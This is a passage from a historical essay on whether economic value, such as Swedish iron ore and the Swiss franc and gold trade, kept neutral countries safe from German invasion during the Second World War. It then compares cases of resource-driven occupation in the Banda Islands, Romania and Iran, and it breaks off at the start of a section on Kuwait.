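British officials had already considered this. Dahlquist quotes Frank Ashton-Gwatkin of the Foreign Office telling the Swedes on a visit to Stockholm, "I am afraid we will have to destroy your mines". Britain had also tried to buy up ore to keep it from Germany, but its steel industry could not use that much. When war came, the British let Sweden keep selling Germany 10 million tons a year, as it had before. Dahlquist thinks this was probably because they planned to stop the ships at Narvik.

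Narvik was a chokepoint in winter, when the northern Baltic froze and ore for Germany went by rail to this ice-free Norwegian port and then down the coast by ship. The Soviet attack on Finland at the end of November 1939 gave Britain and France a pretext to go there. In January 1940 they asked Norway and Sweden to let an expedition land at Narvik and cross Sweden to help the Finns. According to *Justifiable caution* (Gilmour, 2025), the expedition's real aim was to seize the railway and the mines, and helping Finland was very much secondary.

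Norway and Sweden refused to admit Allied troops. Germany had made clear that it would counterattack if the Allies landed, so Swedish consent would have turned the ore fields into a battlefield. The danger passed in March, when Finland and the Soviet Union made peace, partly through Swedish diplomacy. The Allies had little use for the ore and wanted to deny it to Germany, so they stood to gain from seizing the mines even if the fighting wrecked them. The ore therefore gave Sweden no protection against the Allies and was the main reason they wanted to come.

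German officers also made plans for the mines. In February 1940 the armed forces' planners drafted a proposal for a detachment to "secure" the railway between Luleå and Narvik, with Swedish agreement and without occupying the country. The Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, prepared Operation Eisberg. If the Allies landed in Norway, its agents would sabotage the railway, the power supply and the mines themselves, which Germany supposedly could not do without, to keep the Allies from using them. Hitler stopped the operation only because it might have given away his own plan to invade Norway.

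The German navy had wanted bases in Norway since 1926, to avoid being bottled up in the North Sea as it had been in the First World War. Gilmour lists the ore from Narvik as one aim of the invasion, along with an Atlantic coastline for submarines and a secure northern flank. Donges also counts access to the ore among Hitler's reasons for invading. It is hard to say whether Germany would have invaded for the bases alone, but the Allied interest in Narvik alarmed Hitler and made him more receptive to the navy's proposal.

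Norway thus suffered for ore that was mostly Sweden's. Its own deposits supplied less than 6 percent of Germany's ore imports in 1938, so it had little ore to bargain with. Much more ore was shipped along its coast, and each side wanted to control that traffic. Germany could also seize the port without disrupting the mines.

The port was less necessary than German planners had supposed. They had estimated that 3.2 million tons a year from northern Sweden could reach them by another route. In the second half of 1940, Luleå shipped ore at an annual rate of 11.2 million tons. That rate overstates what the Baltic route could carry in a full year, because most of those months were free of ice, but it suggests that Germany could have met much of its need by shipping more in summer and storing ore for the winter.

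### Why Germany left Sweden alone

When Germany attacked Denmark and Norway, it wanted the Swedes to understand that only pro-German neutrality and "complete fulfilment of all delivery obligations" would preserve their independence. This message, which Gilmour quotes, is the most direct evidence that the trade and Sweden's safety were connected. It does not show that Germany feared losing the ore, because a customer with that fear would try not to provoke its supplier, and Germany was confident enough to threaten Sweden. The deliveries were a concession Sweden made to avoid attack, much as in Golson's model.

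Germany does not seem to have seriously considered invading Sweden in 1940. Gilmour finds no evidence of a plan from that year, and the main archive of Luftwaffe operations contains no Swedish targets until 1943. He argues that military threats got Germany what it wanted without tying down several divisions needed for the campaign in France. This explanation is partly economic, since ore was much of what Germany wanted, but it depends on the need for troops elsewhere, not on whether an invasion would have damaged the mines. Fritz cites a German analysis from 1940 which concluded that the advantages of incorporating Sweden would outweigh the drawbacks. The analysis concerned the economic order Germany planned for Europe and did not propose an attack, but its conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that German officials thought Sweden was valuable only if left alone.

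The occupation of Norway and Denmark also reduced what Germany could gain by conquering Sweden. The sea blockade that followed cut Sweden off from western markets, which had accounted for 70 percent of its foreign trade. Germany was now Sweden's only large ore customer and its only source of coal, so Sweden could hardly threaten to stop selling. The only significant rival buyer was Britain, which got small cargoes of bearings and machinery out by aircraft and fast blockade-running ships. Germany already had most of what conquest would have brought, at a fixed price and without paying for an occupation. This is an economic reason for peace, perhaps the best one available, but it depends as much on Sweden's isolation as on Germany's need for its ore.

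Sweden made military concessions too. From the summer of 1940 it let Germany move supplies and soldiers on leave through the country to and from Norway, and Dahlquist puts the number of soldiers carried at more than 2 million. In June 1941 it let a fully armed division of 14,712 men cross from Norway to Finland for the attack on the Soviet Union. *Schwedische Reaktionen auf die deutsche Politik im Osten 1939—1943* attributes this second concession mainly to fear of Germany and a little to love of Finland. The prime minister, Per Albin Hansson, privately admitted that the transit to Norway departed from neutrality. Use of the railways was one of the main things Germany could have gained by occupying Sweden, and Sweden lost little materially by granting it. Because ore and transit flowed at the same time, we cannot tell from the record which did more to keep Germany satisfied.

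The clearest case of Germans planning an invasion dates from 1943. *German Plans for an Invasion of Sweden in 1943* (Pozzato and Samuels, 2022) describes a study delivered on 31 March 1943 by General Adolf von Schell, commander of a panzer division in Norway. His orders were to assume that Allied troops had landed in northern Norway and were advancing into Sweden towards Kiruna, the main mining town, and that the Swedes would not put up unified resistance. Rudolph Bamler, the general who gave the orders, published an account in 1946 while a prisoner in the Soviet Union. In it, German columns would cut off the north of Sweden while airborne troops seized Kiruna to stop the retreating Swedes from forming new lines. The planners expected the Swedes to wreck the roads as they withdrew, so they set aside Norwegian civilians and Russian prisoners to repair them. Bamler does not say that the airborne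 landing was meant to save the mines from demolition.

Historians still disagree about whether Hitler meant to carry this out. Walther Hubatsch considered it a theoretical exercise, useful at best for training, and the German commander in Norway offered to swear that nobody had intended to attack Sweden. Jan Linder believes that Hitler intended to go ahead and gave up only after the German defeat at Kursk. Pozzato and Samuels conclude that the forces in Norway were too weak for the operation, which needed around a dozen divisions. Germany did not hold back for the sake of the ore in either Hubatsch's or Linder's account. In the scenario that Schell received, the Germans would enter Sweden in response to an Allied advance on the mines.

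Swedish resistance would by then have been much stiffer than in 1940. Sweden had no plan before February 1940 for meeting an attack from Norway, and it spent the following years calling up troops, buying weapons and fortifying the frontier. In January 1943 the Evening Post report *Concern in Sweden* (1943) described standing orders from the commander-in-chief that units which lost contact with each other in an invasion were to ignore any order to surrender, however genuine it seemed. Standing orders make a threat to resist more believable, as they do a demolition threat. Rearmament helps to explain why Germany would have needed so many divisions in 1943, but it cannot explain why Germany stayed out in 1940, when Sweden was weak and Germany had just overrun two of its neighbours.

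Slight evidence suggests that Sweden prepared to destroy its mines. In February 1942 the Press Association's *Swedes Prepare*, citing "Scandinavian circles in London", reported that plans for the destruction of iron ore mines were ready. The report seems to place these mines near the coast south of Stockholm, about a thousand kilometres from Kiruna. It adds that Sweden was open about its defences because it wanted to show what an invasion would involve. A demolition threat works only if the other side hears of it, and the report does not show whether German leaders heard of this one or believed it. Neither the message of April 1940 nor the orders for Schell's study treated the possible loss of the mines as a reason to leave Sweden alone.

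### Allied pressure to cut the trade

As Germany lost ground in 1943, Britain and the United States pressed Sweden to sell it less. That September, Sweden agreed to cut its ore exports from 10 million tons a year to 7 million in 1944. Fritz explains that German negotiators protested but then accepted the cut because it spared the low-phosphorus ore that mattered most to their armaments industry. Early in 1944 the Allies asked Sweden to reduce all its exports to Germany, and Sweden refused. The Allies could not replace Germany as a trading partner, and without German coal Swedish industry would have been in serious trouble.

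The Allies dealt directly with SKF over ball bearings. In the spring of 1944 the company agreed to severely limit its shipments to Germany for six months in return for 22 million kronor in cash. The United States also promised SKF the equivalent of 140 million kronor for the bombing of its Schweinfurt works and released the company's frozen American assets. Exports of finished bearings to Germany fell from 6,129 tons in 1943 to 1,016 in 1944. But exports of the steel for making them rose from 12,520 tons to 20,820, and Sweden also sent more bearing machinery, so German plants could make up part of the loss. Fritz says the Allies knew nothing about these increases. German output of aircraft, tanks and other arms was on average 25 percent higher in 1944 than in 1943.

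The trade collapsed in the autumn of 1944. When the chief German negotiator complained, the Swedish foreign minister told him that Sweden had put its own interests first throughout the war. If Germany's need for the ore had kept its army out, each cut in supply would have put Sweden in more danger. Germany did not attack, most likely because it was retreating on every front and had no divisions to spare.

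Hitler may have thought that German force protected the ore supply. According to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned military history site, he objected when his generals asked to evacuate Estonia in September 1944, arguing that German troops in the Baltic states were deterring Sweden from cutting off the ore. This may have been an excuse, since he disliked giving up ground anywhere. The army left the Estonian mainland that month but stayed in western Latvia until the end of the war. Sweden stopped shipping ore to Germany in January 1945 despite those troops.

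## Did banking keep Germany out of Switzerland?

Switzerland sold Germany a currency that people beyond German control would accept. This was harder to capture than Sweden's mines, which an army could have seized while continuing to ship the ore. Germany bought Swiss francs with gold, much of it looted, and spent many of them on raw materials from other countries. In 1946 the directors of the Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, claimed that these dealings had kept Germany from seriously considering an attack. Supplying francs was probably the one important Swiss service that Germany would have lost by invading. But Germany was making little use of it in the summer and autumn of 1940, when its officers were drafting invasion plans.

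### From looted gold to tungsten

The fullest account of the trade is *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), by the Independent Commission of Experts. The Swiss parliament ordered the inquiry, led by the historian Jean-François Bergier, in 1996 and opened company archives that banking secrecy would otherwise have kept closed.

Foreign suppliers outside German control would no longer take Reichsmarks, so the Reichsbank, the German central bank, had to pay in something else. When the war began, it held gold worth about 1.1 billion francs, including the reserves of Austria and Czechoslovakia. Germany then took gold worth 1.58 billion francs from the central banks of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Its currency-control officials acquired another 311 million francs' worth, largely by expropriating individuals. The SS delivered 2.6 tons of gold, some of it dental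 gold, worth about 12.5 million francs in total, which it had taken from Holocaust victims in Eastern Europe.

The Reichsbank shipped bars and coins to Bern, where the National Bank bought them for francs. Germany spent about half its francs in Switzerland and the rest elsewhere, on goods such as Romanian oil and Spanish and Portuguese tungsten, a metal used in armour-piercing shells and cutting tools. Foreign central banks could then exchange the francs they had accumulated for gold at the National Bank. During the war, Portugal's net gold purchases there came to 451.5 million francs, Spain's to 185.1 million and Romania's to 102.3 million. Gold from the Belgian reserves could therefore end up in Portugal as payment for tungsten, although Portugal had bought the gold from a neutral central bank and not from Germany.

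Between 1940 and 1945 the National Bank bought gold worth 1,231 million francs from the Reichsbank, and Swiss commercial banks bought another 101 million. The Reichsbank also sent gold worth about 500 million to accounts that it and other central banks kept in Bern. Almost four fifths of the Reichsbank's gold shipments abroad went through Switzerland.

Germany could also use dollars until June 1941, when it and the United States froze each other's assets. After that, the Swiss franc was the only international currency the Axis powers could use to buy arms on the European market. Romania refused to sign any economic agreement with Germany unless it received francs, which it wanted to buy Swiss weapons. Fewer than a tenth of Germany's foreign payments involved foreign currency, according to the Independent Commission of Experts, but those payments covered some materials that Germany could hardly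 get otherwise. But in the summer of 1942 the Reichsbank began selling gold directly to Portugal from its deposit in Bern. So at least one important supplier would take German gold without the Swiss National Bank buying it first, though the gold still passed through Switzerland.

### What an invader would have captured

Foreigners accepted francs because they could exchange them for gold or Swiss goods, and because the Swiss National Bank, which issued them, was independent of Germany. If German officials had run the bank, a franc might have been worth little more to a Portuguese mine owner than a Reichsmark. The bank had also moved much of its gold across the Atlantic before the fighting reached Western Europe. From June 1941 American controls blocked almost two thirds of its reserves, and the United States would hardly have released them to a bank under German occupation.

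An invader could have seized the remaining third. The National Bank's gold was worth 2.86 billion francs when the war began, so that third would have been worth nearly 1 billion, about half of the 2 billion francs that the Reichsbank had at its disposal over the whole war. That would have been tempting, but Germany already had looted gold. It was short of people who would accept it, and an invasion would have removed the most important of them.

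### A credit that an occupier could have taken by force

Most trade between the two countries went through a clearing account, so Germany did not have to pay in gold or foreign currency. A Swiss firm that imported German coal paid francs into the account, and the francs went to Swiss firms that had exported goods to Germany. German traders settled in Reichsmarks in the same way. If Germany bought more than it sold, the account ran short of francs and Swiss exporters had to wait for their money. Under a clearing credit, the Swiss government guaranteed their payment, and Germany owed the difference.

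Switzerland granted Germany 150 million francs in clearing credit on 9 August 1940, seven weeks after the French armistice. In July 1941 it raised the amount to 850 million. By the end of the war, its clearing credits to Germany and Italy came to 1.12 billion francs. The credits financed large arms purchases in Switzerland. The Swiss government kept the 850 million figure from the public, partly out of consideration for the Allies.

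The credit looks very much like a concession in Golson's sense. In July 1940 the foreign minister, Marcel Pilet-Golaz, wrote to the Swiss ambassador in Berlin that he hoped the trade talks would show Switzerland's willingness to adapt to the new situation and to collaborate with Germany in business. In May 1944 Jean Hotz, the head of the government's Trade Division, told a parliamentary committee what Switzerland had received in return. Without the agreement of July 1941, he said, the country would have had to spend about 1 billion francs more on mobilisation every year. He was defending his own policy, so the figure deserves some caution.

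Germany could have obtained this kind of credit from an occupied Switzerland. The Axis powers ran up clearing debts of 33 billion Reichsmarks across Europe, mostly at the expense of occupied countries, and the Independent Commission of Experts put the Swiss share at about 2 percent. If the credit protected Switzerland, it did so by giving Germany, without an invasion, some of what it could have taken by conquest. The franc offered a different kind of protection, because conquest would have ruined the currency.

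### Arms, electricity and the Alpine railways

Before the fall of France, Swiss arms makers sold mainly to Germany's enemies. From September 1939 to June 1940, they exported arms, ammunition and fuses worth 94.5 million francs to Britain and France and only 0.3 million to Germany. The trade then reversed, and the Axis countries took 84 percent of Swiss munitions exports from 1940 to 1944, Swissinfo reports. The commission's final report gives yearly figures for arms and for coal carried through the Alps to Italy, while it charts gold purchases by quarter and describes the trend in its text.

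| Year | Gold bought from the Reichsbank by the National Bank | Arms, ammunition and fuses sold to Germany (million francs) | Coal carried to Italy (million tons) | Share of Italy's coal imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Small | 34.6 | 4.8 | 35% |
| 1941 | Very large from the last quarter | 153.8 | 5.8 | 51% |
| 1942 | Large | 174.4 | 5.1 | 48% |
| 1943 | Large | 200.3 | 3.3 | 54% |
| 1944 | Much smaller from the second quarter | 43.2 | 2.5 | 62% |

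Swiss firms supplied only about 1 percent of Germany's finished armaments and about 3 percent of its machine tools. They supplied a larger share of a few specialised products, including 10 percent of the graphite electrodes used to make electric steel and probably more of the time fuses in anti-aircraft shells, which Swiss watchmakers were well equipped to produce. German factories also relied on Swiss machines to cut gears for aircraft and tank engines. The Independent Commission of Experts could not establish how far German industry could have replaced such goods.

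Switzerland exported 1.1 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity to Germany in 1940, equal to about 1.5 percent of the 74 billion that Germany itself produced in 1942. But much of the power went to aluminium and chemical works just across the Rhine, and one of them, at Rheinfelden, made about a tenth of Germany's aluminium. The Swiss threatened several times in 1942 and 1943 to cut off the power when German coal arrived late, but the electricity companies, which wanted to keep selling, made sure the threats were not carried out.

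The railways mattered more to Italy than to Germany, at least until 1943. Italy had received three quarters of its coal by sea until the British blockade forced it to bring all of it overland. The Swiss lines through the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels soon carried about half of that coal. Switzerland never used this traffic to bargain for better terms. It let coal through until February 1945, although it began to restrict other goods in 1943 and 1944. German troops and their equipment mostly went by the Brenner line through Austria.

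An occupier might have kept much of this going, as in the cases Liberman studied. Dams and turbines do not depend on trust, but arms production might have suffered more because it relied on skilled workers and imported materials.

### Invasion plans before the gold boom

Within days of the French armistice in June 1940, German army staff officers began drafting plans to invade Switzerland. They revised the plans through the summer and autumn, eventually under the name Operation Tannenbaum. The October version called for eleven German divisions, with Italian forces attacking from the south. Hitler never gave the order, and in November the army command set the plan aside.

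The gold trade was minor in the spring and summer of 1940. The Swiss National Bank bought 27.3 million francs' worth of gold from the Reichsbank between March and May, and sold 19.5 million back in July. The Reichsbank could still use dollars, so it depended less on the franc than it did later. Its gold sales to Switzerland became very large only in the last quarter of 1941, when most of the German army was fighting in the Soviet Union and few divisions could be spared for Switzerland. The sales stayed high through 1943. Germany might have had the divisions to invade in 1940, but the large gold sales cannot explain its restraint that year unless its leaders foresaw how much they would need francs.

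At least one German official saw the value of the franc early. In November 1940 the chairman of the Swiss National Bank, Ernst Weber, forwarded to the government a letter from Per Jacobsson, chief economist of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which served central banks. Jacobsson reported that Emil Puhl, the Reichsbank's vice-president, thought the convertibility of the franc "constitutes a reason for leaving Switzerland free". No other document connects the franc so directly with Swiss independence while Tannenbaum was under consideration. But the letter gives a central banker's opinion at second hand, and there is no sign that Hitler or the generals had asked for it. Weber did not mention the point in his covering letter and wrote instead about Switzerland's needs and the benefit of a free currency to the continent.

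A better-known remark comes from Walther Funk, the economics minister and president of the Reichsbank, who supposedly said that Germany could not do without Swiss finance for even two months. Writers usually trace this to a memorandum of 3 June 1943 by Carl Clodius, an economic official at the German foreign ministry, so the source is a diplomat's summary of Funk's view. The remark concerned the exchange of gold and currency in Switzerland, and German officials were then arguing over how hard to press the Swiss in trade talks. Funk had an interest in protecting the gold and currency exchanges from other ministries. The Independent Commission of Experts warns that German offices called almost every Swiss delivery essential when they fought over resources. In December 1944, one department even classed a piece of rock crystal as "essential to the war effort".

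Funk may not have been merely exaggerating. The minutes of a January 1944 meeting in Berlin record that imports of Swiss goods were by then "mostly of no interest to Germany", but also that Puhl called the gold and currency dealings in Switzerland "of vital importance to the war". The officials were no longer calling everything Swiss indispensable, which makes Puhl's claim more believable. But neither he nor Funk was discussing what would happen if Germany invaded.

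Hitler once held back for fear of losing Swiss supplies. Early in 1943 the two countries had no trade agreement, and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel wanted to withhold raw materials until Switzerland delivered more. According to a note of 12 March, Hitler wanted to be tough but not to go too far, because in an open trade war the Swiss would find alternatives through Italy. This approach guided German trade policy until the end of the war. The note is close to the evidence needed to show that Switzerland's economic value protected it, but Hitler was weighing an embargo rather than an invasion, and the note does not mention the franc. Swiss intelligence reported that same month that Hitler's headquarters was discussing an attack, but this may well have been a false alarm.

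### The army, the redoubt and the tunnels

Many Swiss have credited their army with keeping Germany out. Switzerland called up more than 400,000 men in September 1939 and mobilised again in May 1940. After France fell, the commander-in-chief, General Henri Guisan, decided to move the main defence into the Alps, and he explained the plan to his senior officers on 25 July. Troops in the lowlands would only delay an invader, while most of the army held a mountain redoubt with fortresses guarding its main entrances. The invader would get Zurich, with its banks and factories, but the Swiss would hold the Gotthard or wreck it.

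The dates are a problem for this account too. In July 1940 Guisan had just sent a large part of the army home, and the redoubt took years to build. The railway tunnels were still only partly mined by the summer of 1942. Laying charges in a working tunnel was difficult, costly and dangerous for the trains, and the railway lobby disliked the project. Yet the Independent Commission of Experts reports that the Germans seem to have been convinced from 1940 onward that the tunnels were already mined. The tunnels may therefore have protected Switzerland before the explosives were in place. That protection would have been limited in 1940, because the Swiss lines carried only about a third of Italy's coal imports that year and Italy would have borne most of the loss.

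In 1940 Switzerland had mountains and an army that it could quickly call up again. German planners thought they would need eleven divisions and Italian help to overcome them. Hitler was occupied first with Britain and then with preparing to attack the Soviet Union. Axis territory almost surrounded Switzerland, which was already offering goods on credit, so Germany could get much of what it wanted without a campaign, as it could in Sweden. Together, these are the most plausible explanation for why Germany did not invade in 1940, though nobody has found a document in which Hitler gives his reasons. The economy may have played a part, but mostly through goods and credit, which an occupier could also have taken.

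From late 1941 the franc may have added to Switzerland's safety. The Independent Commission of Experts accepts that financial services could have had a "security effect", but rejects the idea that the National Bank bought the gold for that reason. It adds that the bank kept the government from using the franc as leverage in negotiations by treating the purchases as ordinary business. That is a fair criticism of how the Swiss bargained with Germany, but it matters less to whether the franc helped deter an invasion, because the franc would have lost most of its value to Germany under occupation whether or not the Swiss had threatened to stop the trade.

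### What investors believed

The economists Frey and Kucher (2000), in *History as Reflected in Capital Markets*, used bond prices to find out how people with money at stake judged events at the time. They studied bonds of Germany, Austria, France, Belgium and Switzerland, all issued in Swiss francs and traded on the Swiss exchange. The monthly prices run from December 1928 for Switzerland, and from December 1933 for the others, to the end of 1948. The economists identified dates from the prices instead of starting with a list of events. They moved a 36-month window along each series, one month at a time, and tested whether the price level had shifted in the middle of it, allowing for the previous month's price and the movement of the whole market. They then searched the most promising windows for the dates of significant shifts and looked for events that might explain them.

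Swiss bonds fell by 4 percent relative to the market in April 1933, after Hitler consolidated his dictatorship, and by 6 percent in March 1935, when Germany reintroduced conscription. They rose by 3 percent in October 1939, just after the war began, and by 4 percent in both June 1940 and June 1941, when Germany was attacking other countries. *Krieg und Finanzmarkt* (Kucher and Frey 1998), an earlier article on the military threat to Switzerland, also gives prewar events as the clearest examples of danger that bond prices reflected.

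The increases are relative to the bonds of countries at war or under occupation, so they show only that investors thought Switzerland a better risk than those countries in the summer of 1940, not that they thought it safe. The exchange was also closed from 10 May to 8 July 1940, when many people feared that Germany would go around the French fortifications through Switzerland. There are therefore no prices for the most frightening weeks, and the date of the June shift can only be approximate. Investors also knew nothing about Tannenbaum. None of the shifts coincides with the first clearing credit or with the surge in gold sales late in 1941, and even if one did, it would not show what German leaders thought.

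The study is more useful for judging what an invasion would have done to the Swiss franc. Austrian bonds lost 46 percent relative to the market when Germany annexed the country in 1938, partly because they came under German exchange controls. When trading resumed after the invasion of 1940, Belgian bonds were 35 percent lower and French bonds 31 percent lower. Investors evidently had much less trust in a country's promise to pay once Germany controlled it. Bonds differ from banknotes, but Romanian or Portuguese holders of Swiss francs would probably have reacted similarly.

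### The cost after the war

The gold purchases that might have protected Switzerland from Germany also angered Germany's enemies. Britain and the United States publicly warned neutral countries about looted gold in January 1943, and that summer the governor of the Bank of France gave the National Bank strong grounds to suspect that gold from the Belgian reserves had gone to Berlin. When the National Bank's managers debated the purchases in July and August, Weber argued that the gold standard obliged them to buy. Gottlieb Bachmann, the president of the bank's council, warned of the political danger and recalled that Sweden and the Netherlands had refused gold in the First World War. The bank kept buying. The Independent Commission of Experts judged that by then neither defence nor the stability of the currency was a weighty reason to do so, and that the bank had become "a prisoner of its earlier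 actions".

The Allies did not press Switzerland as hard as they could have, partly because they found it useful too. During the war the National Bank bought more gold from the United States and Britain than from Germany, and the Allies used francs for diplomacy and espionage, among other things. Switzerland also hosted the International Committee of the Red Cross, which looked after Allied prisoners. In January 1945 Joseph Grew, the American under secretary of state, advised against too much pressure, citing the benefits of Swiss neutrality and the help Switzerland might give in rebuilding Europe's economy. On 8 March Switzerland agreed to stop buying German gold, with a few exceptions. On 11 April it made a much looser agreement with the Reichsbank, and gold deliveries continued until the last weeks of the war.

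Under the Washington Agreement of May 1946, Switzerland paid the Allies 250 million francs, half of it from the National Bank, and the Allies gave up all claims over the gold. The sum was about a fifth of what the National Bank had paid the Reichsbank for gold. The Allies had based their calculations mainly on the Belgian gold. They did not yet know what had happened to the Dutch reserves or to gold from private owners, and by the time the Dutch government learned that some of its gold had gone to Switzerland, it was too late to change the terms. Just under 120 kilograms of the gold that the SS had taken from Holocaust victims had also reached Switzerland.

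The question returned in the 1990s, when Holocaust victims and their heirs claimed money left in Swiss banks. In May 1998 the Independent Commission of Experts published an interim report, *Switzerland and Gold Transactions in the Second World War* (1998). According to a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times (1998), it was the first study commissioned by the Swiss government to state clearly that the National Bank's wartime managers had known they were buying stolen gold. Swiss officials replied that they saw no need for further amends. The World Jewish Congress and lawyers for the victims renewed their call for one settlement of all claims, JTA reported. That August, Switzerland's two largest banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, agreed to pay $1.25 billion to settle lawsuits in New York. The lawsuits mainly concerned dormant accounts and other assets of Nazi victims, but the settlement also released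 the Swiss government and the National Bank from further claims. The National Bank had bought most of the gold but did not contribute to the settlement.

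## When have valuable resources invited occupation?

Sweden and Switzerland sold Germany what it wanted and kept German troops out. Other suppliers were invaded. The Dutch East India Company bought nutmeg in the Banda Islands for almost twenty years before it destroyed most of their population in 1621. The British government had been the main owner of Iran's oil industry for a generation when it invaded Iran in 1941. Both invaders could already get the product by trade, but they attacked to control who else could have it or because they feared the supply would stop.

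### Nutmeg in the Banda Islands

In the early seventeenth century, almost all the world's nutmeg and mace, two spices from the same fruit, came from the Bandas, a few small volcanic islands in what is now eastern Indonesia. Few suppliers have been so hard to replace. The Dutch East India Company, which had its own army and fleet, wanted to be the only buyer. Nutmeg sold in Europe for many times its price in Banda, and the margin would shrink if English merchants sold it there too.

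From 1602 the company persuaded some of the *orang kaya*, the islands' leading men, to sign contracts promising to sell to nobody else. The islanders did not keep them and could hardly have done so, because they grew little food and Asian merchants brought them rice, sago and cloth in return for spices. The Dutch could not reliably supply the same goods. In 1609 a group of Bandanese killed a Dutch admiral and several dozen of his men, who had come to build a fort. English traders meanwhile set themselves up on the outlying islands of Ai and Run.

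Jan Pieterszoon Coen, governor-general of the Dutch East India Company, arrived in the Banda Islands in 1621 with roughly 2,000 men and soon took the main island, Lonthor. His troops burned villages and starved out the people who had fled to the hills. Japanese mercenaries in Dutch service executed more than forty *orang kaya* (local leaders), and the company shipped several hundred islanders to Batavia (now Jakarta), many of them as slaves. Historians usually estimate that about 15,000 people lived on the islands before the conquest and about 1,000 remained afterwards. Both figures are rough, and some of the missing had escaped by boat to other islands.

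The company then divided the groves into 68 plots, gave them to Dutch settlers and sold the settlers slaves from elsewhere in Asia. It also brought some Bandanese back to teach the newcomers how to tend the trees. Despite smuggling, it kept most of the trade for more than a century and a half.

Nutmeg's rarity made the Banda Islands more valuable to conquer but did not protect the islanders, because the Dutch East India Company needed the trees and very few of the people. Slaves could easily be taught the work. The Bandanese also had no protector. The English East India Company wanted the spices too, but it had agreed in 1619 to cooperate with the Dutch company, and it had too few ships in the region to stop the Dutch governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen.

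### German troops in the Romanian oil fields

As a state with an army, Romania had more room to bargain. In the first winter of the Second World War, trade suited both Romania and Germany. The British blockade had cut Germany off from overseas oil, leaving Romania as one of its few foreign sources. Germany could pay in weapons, which the Romanians badly wanted after the Soviet Union occupied eastern Poland and lengthened its border with Romania.

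Britain bought up Romanian oil, sometimes at unfavourable prices, to leave less for Germany. Dahlquist reports that it also planned to destroy the oil fields and refineries and offered to pay for all the damage, but the Romanian government refused. British agents had reportedly tried to block the Danube, which carried much of the oil, by dumping rocks and sinking barges. Germany therefore had to consider that the oil might stop even if Romania was willing to sell.

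The Soviet Union was a greater danger. In June 1940 it forced Romania to give up Bessarabia and northern Bukovina, which brought the Soviet army much closer to the oil wells. Britain and France had guaranteed Romania's independence in April 1939, but France had fallen and Britain could do little. At the end of August Germany and Italy made Romania hand northern Transylvania to Hungary and guaranteed its remaining territory. General Ion Antonescu took power in September and asked for a German military mission, which arrived in October.

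Germany's military mission to Romania officially came to train the Romanian army. A secret order from Hitler's headquarters, dated 20 September 1940, listed its real tasks. The first was to protect the oil district from destruction or seizure by a third power. Another was to prepare for a war against the Soviet Union from Romanian soil. It is rare to find a document written before troops were sent that so plainly names a resource as a reason for sending them.

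Germany eventually stationed about 50,000 air force personnel in Romania, most of them around the refineries at Ploiești. Romanian oil deliveries to Germany rose from about 1.2 million tons in 1940 to almost 3 million in 1941, counting the oil that went straight to German armies at the front. The 1941 figure equaled about half of Germany's own output of crude and synthetic oil. The troops probably explain only part of the increase, because Germany had also invested heavily in the oil fields and Romania had joined its war against the Soviet Union.

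Even with German troops in the country, the Romanian government kept some bargaining power. It raised oil prices by 200 percent in 1942, and Germany responded by raising the prices of its own goods. Romania also asked for some of the shares in oil companies that Germany had acquired, and the German negotiator agreed. Exports fell in 1942, partly because Romania was using more fuel itself. Dahlquist says that Hitler kept the oil coming by threatening to invade whenever Romania decided to reduce supplies. The threats evidently did not always work, but the German troops already in the country must have made them credible.

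Romanians suffered heavily for the alliance. Their army lost several hundred thousand men in the Soviet Union. Antonescu's government caused the deaths of at least 280,000 Jews in the territories it controlled, a policy of its own that was unrelated to oil. Allied aircraft attacked the refineries in June 1942 and August 1943, then day and night from the spring of 1944 until Romania changed sides that August. Hitler ordered his troops to seize the oil fields and retake Bucharest, but Romanian and Soviet forces drove them out. The Soviet army then occupied the country, and the armistice required Romania to pay $300 million in reparations, largely in goods such as oil.

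### Why Britain and the Soviet Union invaded Iran

The British government held most of the shares in the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which worked the fields in southern Iran under a concession and owned the huge refinery at Abadan on the Persian Gulf. Britain therefore did not need to conquer Iran to get its oil. But Iran was neutral, traded heavily with Germany and employed many German engineers. British officials feared that these Germans would sabotage the oil works or help bring a pro-German government to power, as had happened briefly in neighbouring Iraq in the spring of 1941.

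Germany's attack on the Soviet Union that June made Iran valuable as a supply route as well as for its oil. The new Trans-Iranian Railway, which had mattered mostly to Iranians, ran from the Gulf towards the Caspian Sea. Britain could use it to send the Soviets supplies along a route that German submarines and aircraft could hardly reach. Churchill's war memoirs give both the oil and the route as reasons for the invasion that followed.

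In public, the British and Soviet governments complained only about the Germans in Iran. They demanded that Reza Shah, the country's ruler, expel the Germans, and he yielded too slowly to satisfy either government. On 25 August, British and Soviet troops invaded from opposite sides, and the Iranian army stopped fighting within days.

Sweden had kept Germany satisfied partly by letting its troops use Swedish railways, and Iran could conceivably have made a similar concession to the Allies. But German armies were advancing quickly through the Soviet Union, and a neutral country that carried weapons to the Soviets would have had reason to fear a German attack. Even if Reza Shah had agreed, Britain and the Soviet Union would have had to trust him to keep the route open when the war was going badly. This fits Copeland's argument that a state may attack because it expects to lose supplies it depends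 on, although here the attackers were also concerned about supplies that had barely begun to move.

The invaders secured the supply route and the oil they had come for. About a quarter of the supplies that the United States sent to the Soviet Union, more than 4 million tons, eventually went through Iran. The oil proved even more useful than Britain had expected. After Japan overran Southeast Asia in early 1942, Allied warships could no longer refuel there, so tankers brought them oil from Abadan, more than 8,000 kilometres away (Goralski and Freeburg 1987, *Oil & War*).

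Reza Shah abdicated in September 1941 and his son took the throne. In January 1942 Britain and the Soviet Union promised by treaty to respect Iran's independence and to leave within six months of the end of the war. Ordinary Iranians suffered from the foreign armies' demand for grain, lorries and local currency. Prices rose several times over, crowds rioted for bread in Tehran in December 1942, and hunger and typhus killed an unknown number of people.

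The Soviet army stayed in Iran beyond the 1946 deadline for its withdrawal. It left that May, after protests from Washington and at the United Nations, and after Iran's prime minister promised the Soviets an oil concession of their own. The Iranian parliament later refused to approve the concession. The quarrel among the great powers thus helped Iran recover its independence.

### Kuwait, invaded and then rescued

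Germany needed Romania's oil, but Iraq had plenty of its own when it invaded Kuwait and needed money instead. Its eight-year war with Iran had left it with debts of about $80 billion, and by the summer of 1990 it was behind on payments to several foreign creditors, according to History News Network's *30 Years Later*. Oil earned Iraq $13.3 billion in 1989, half as much as before the war.

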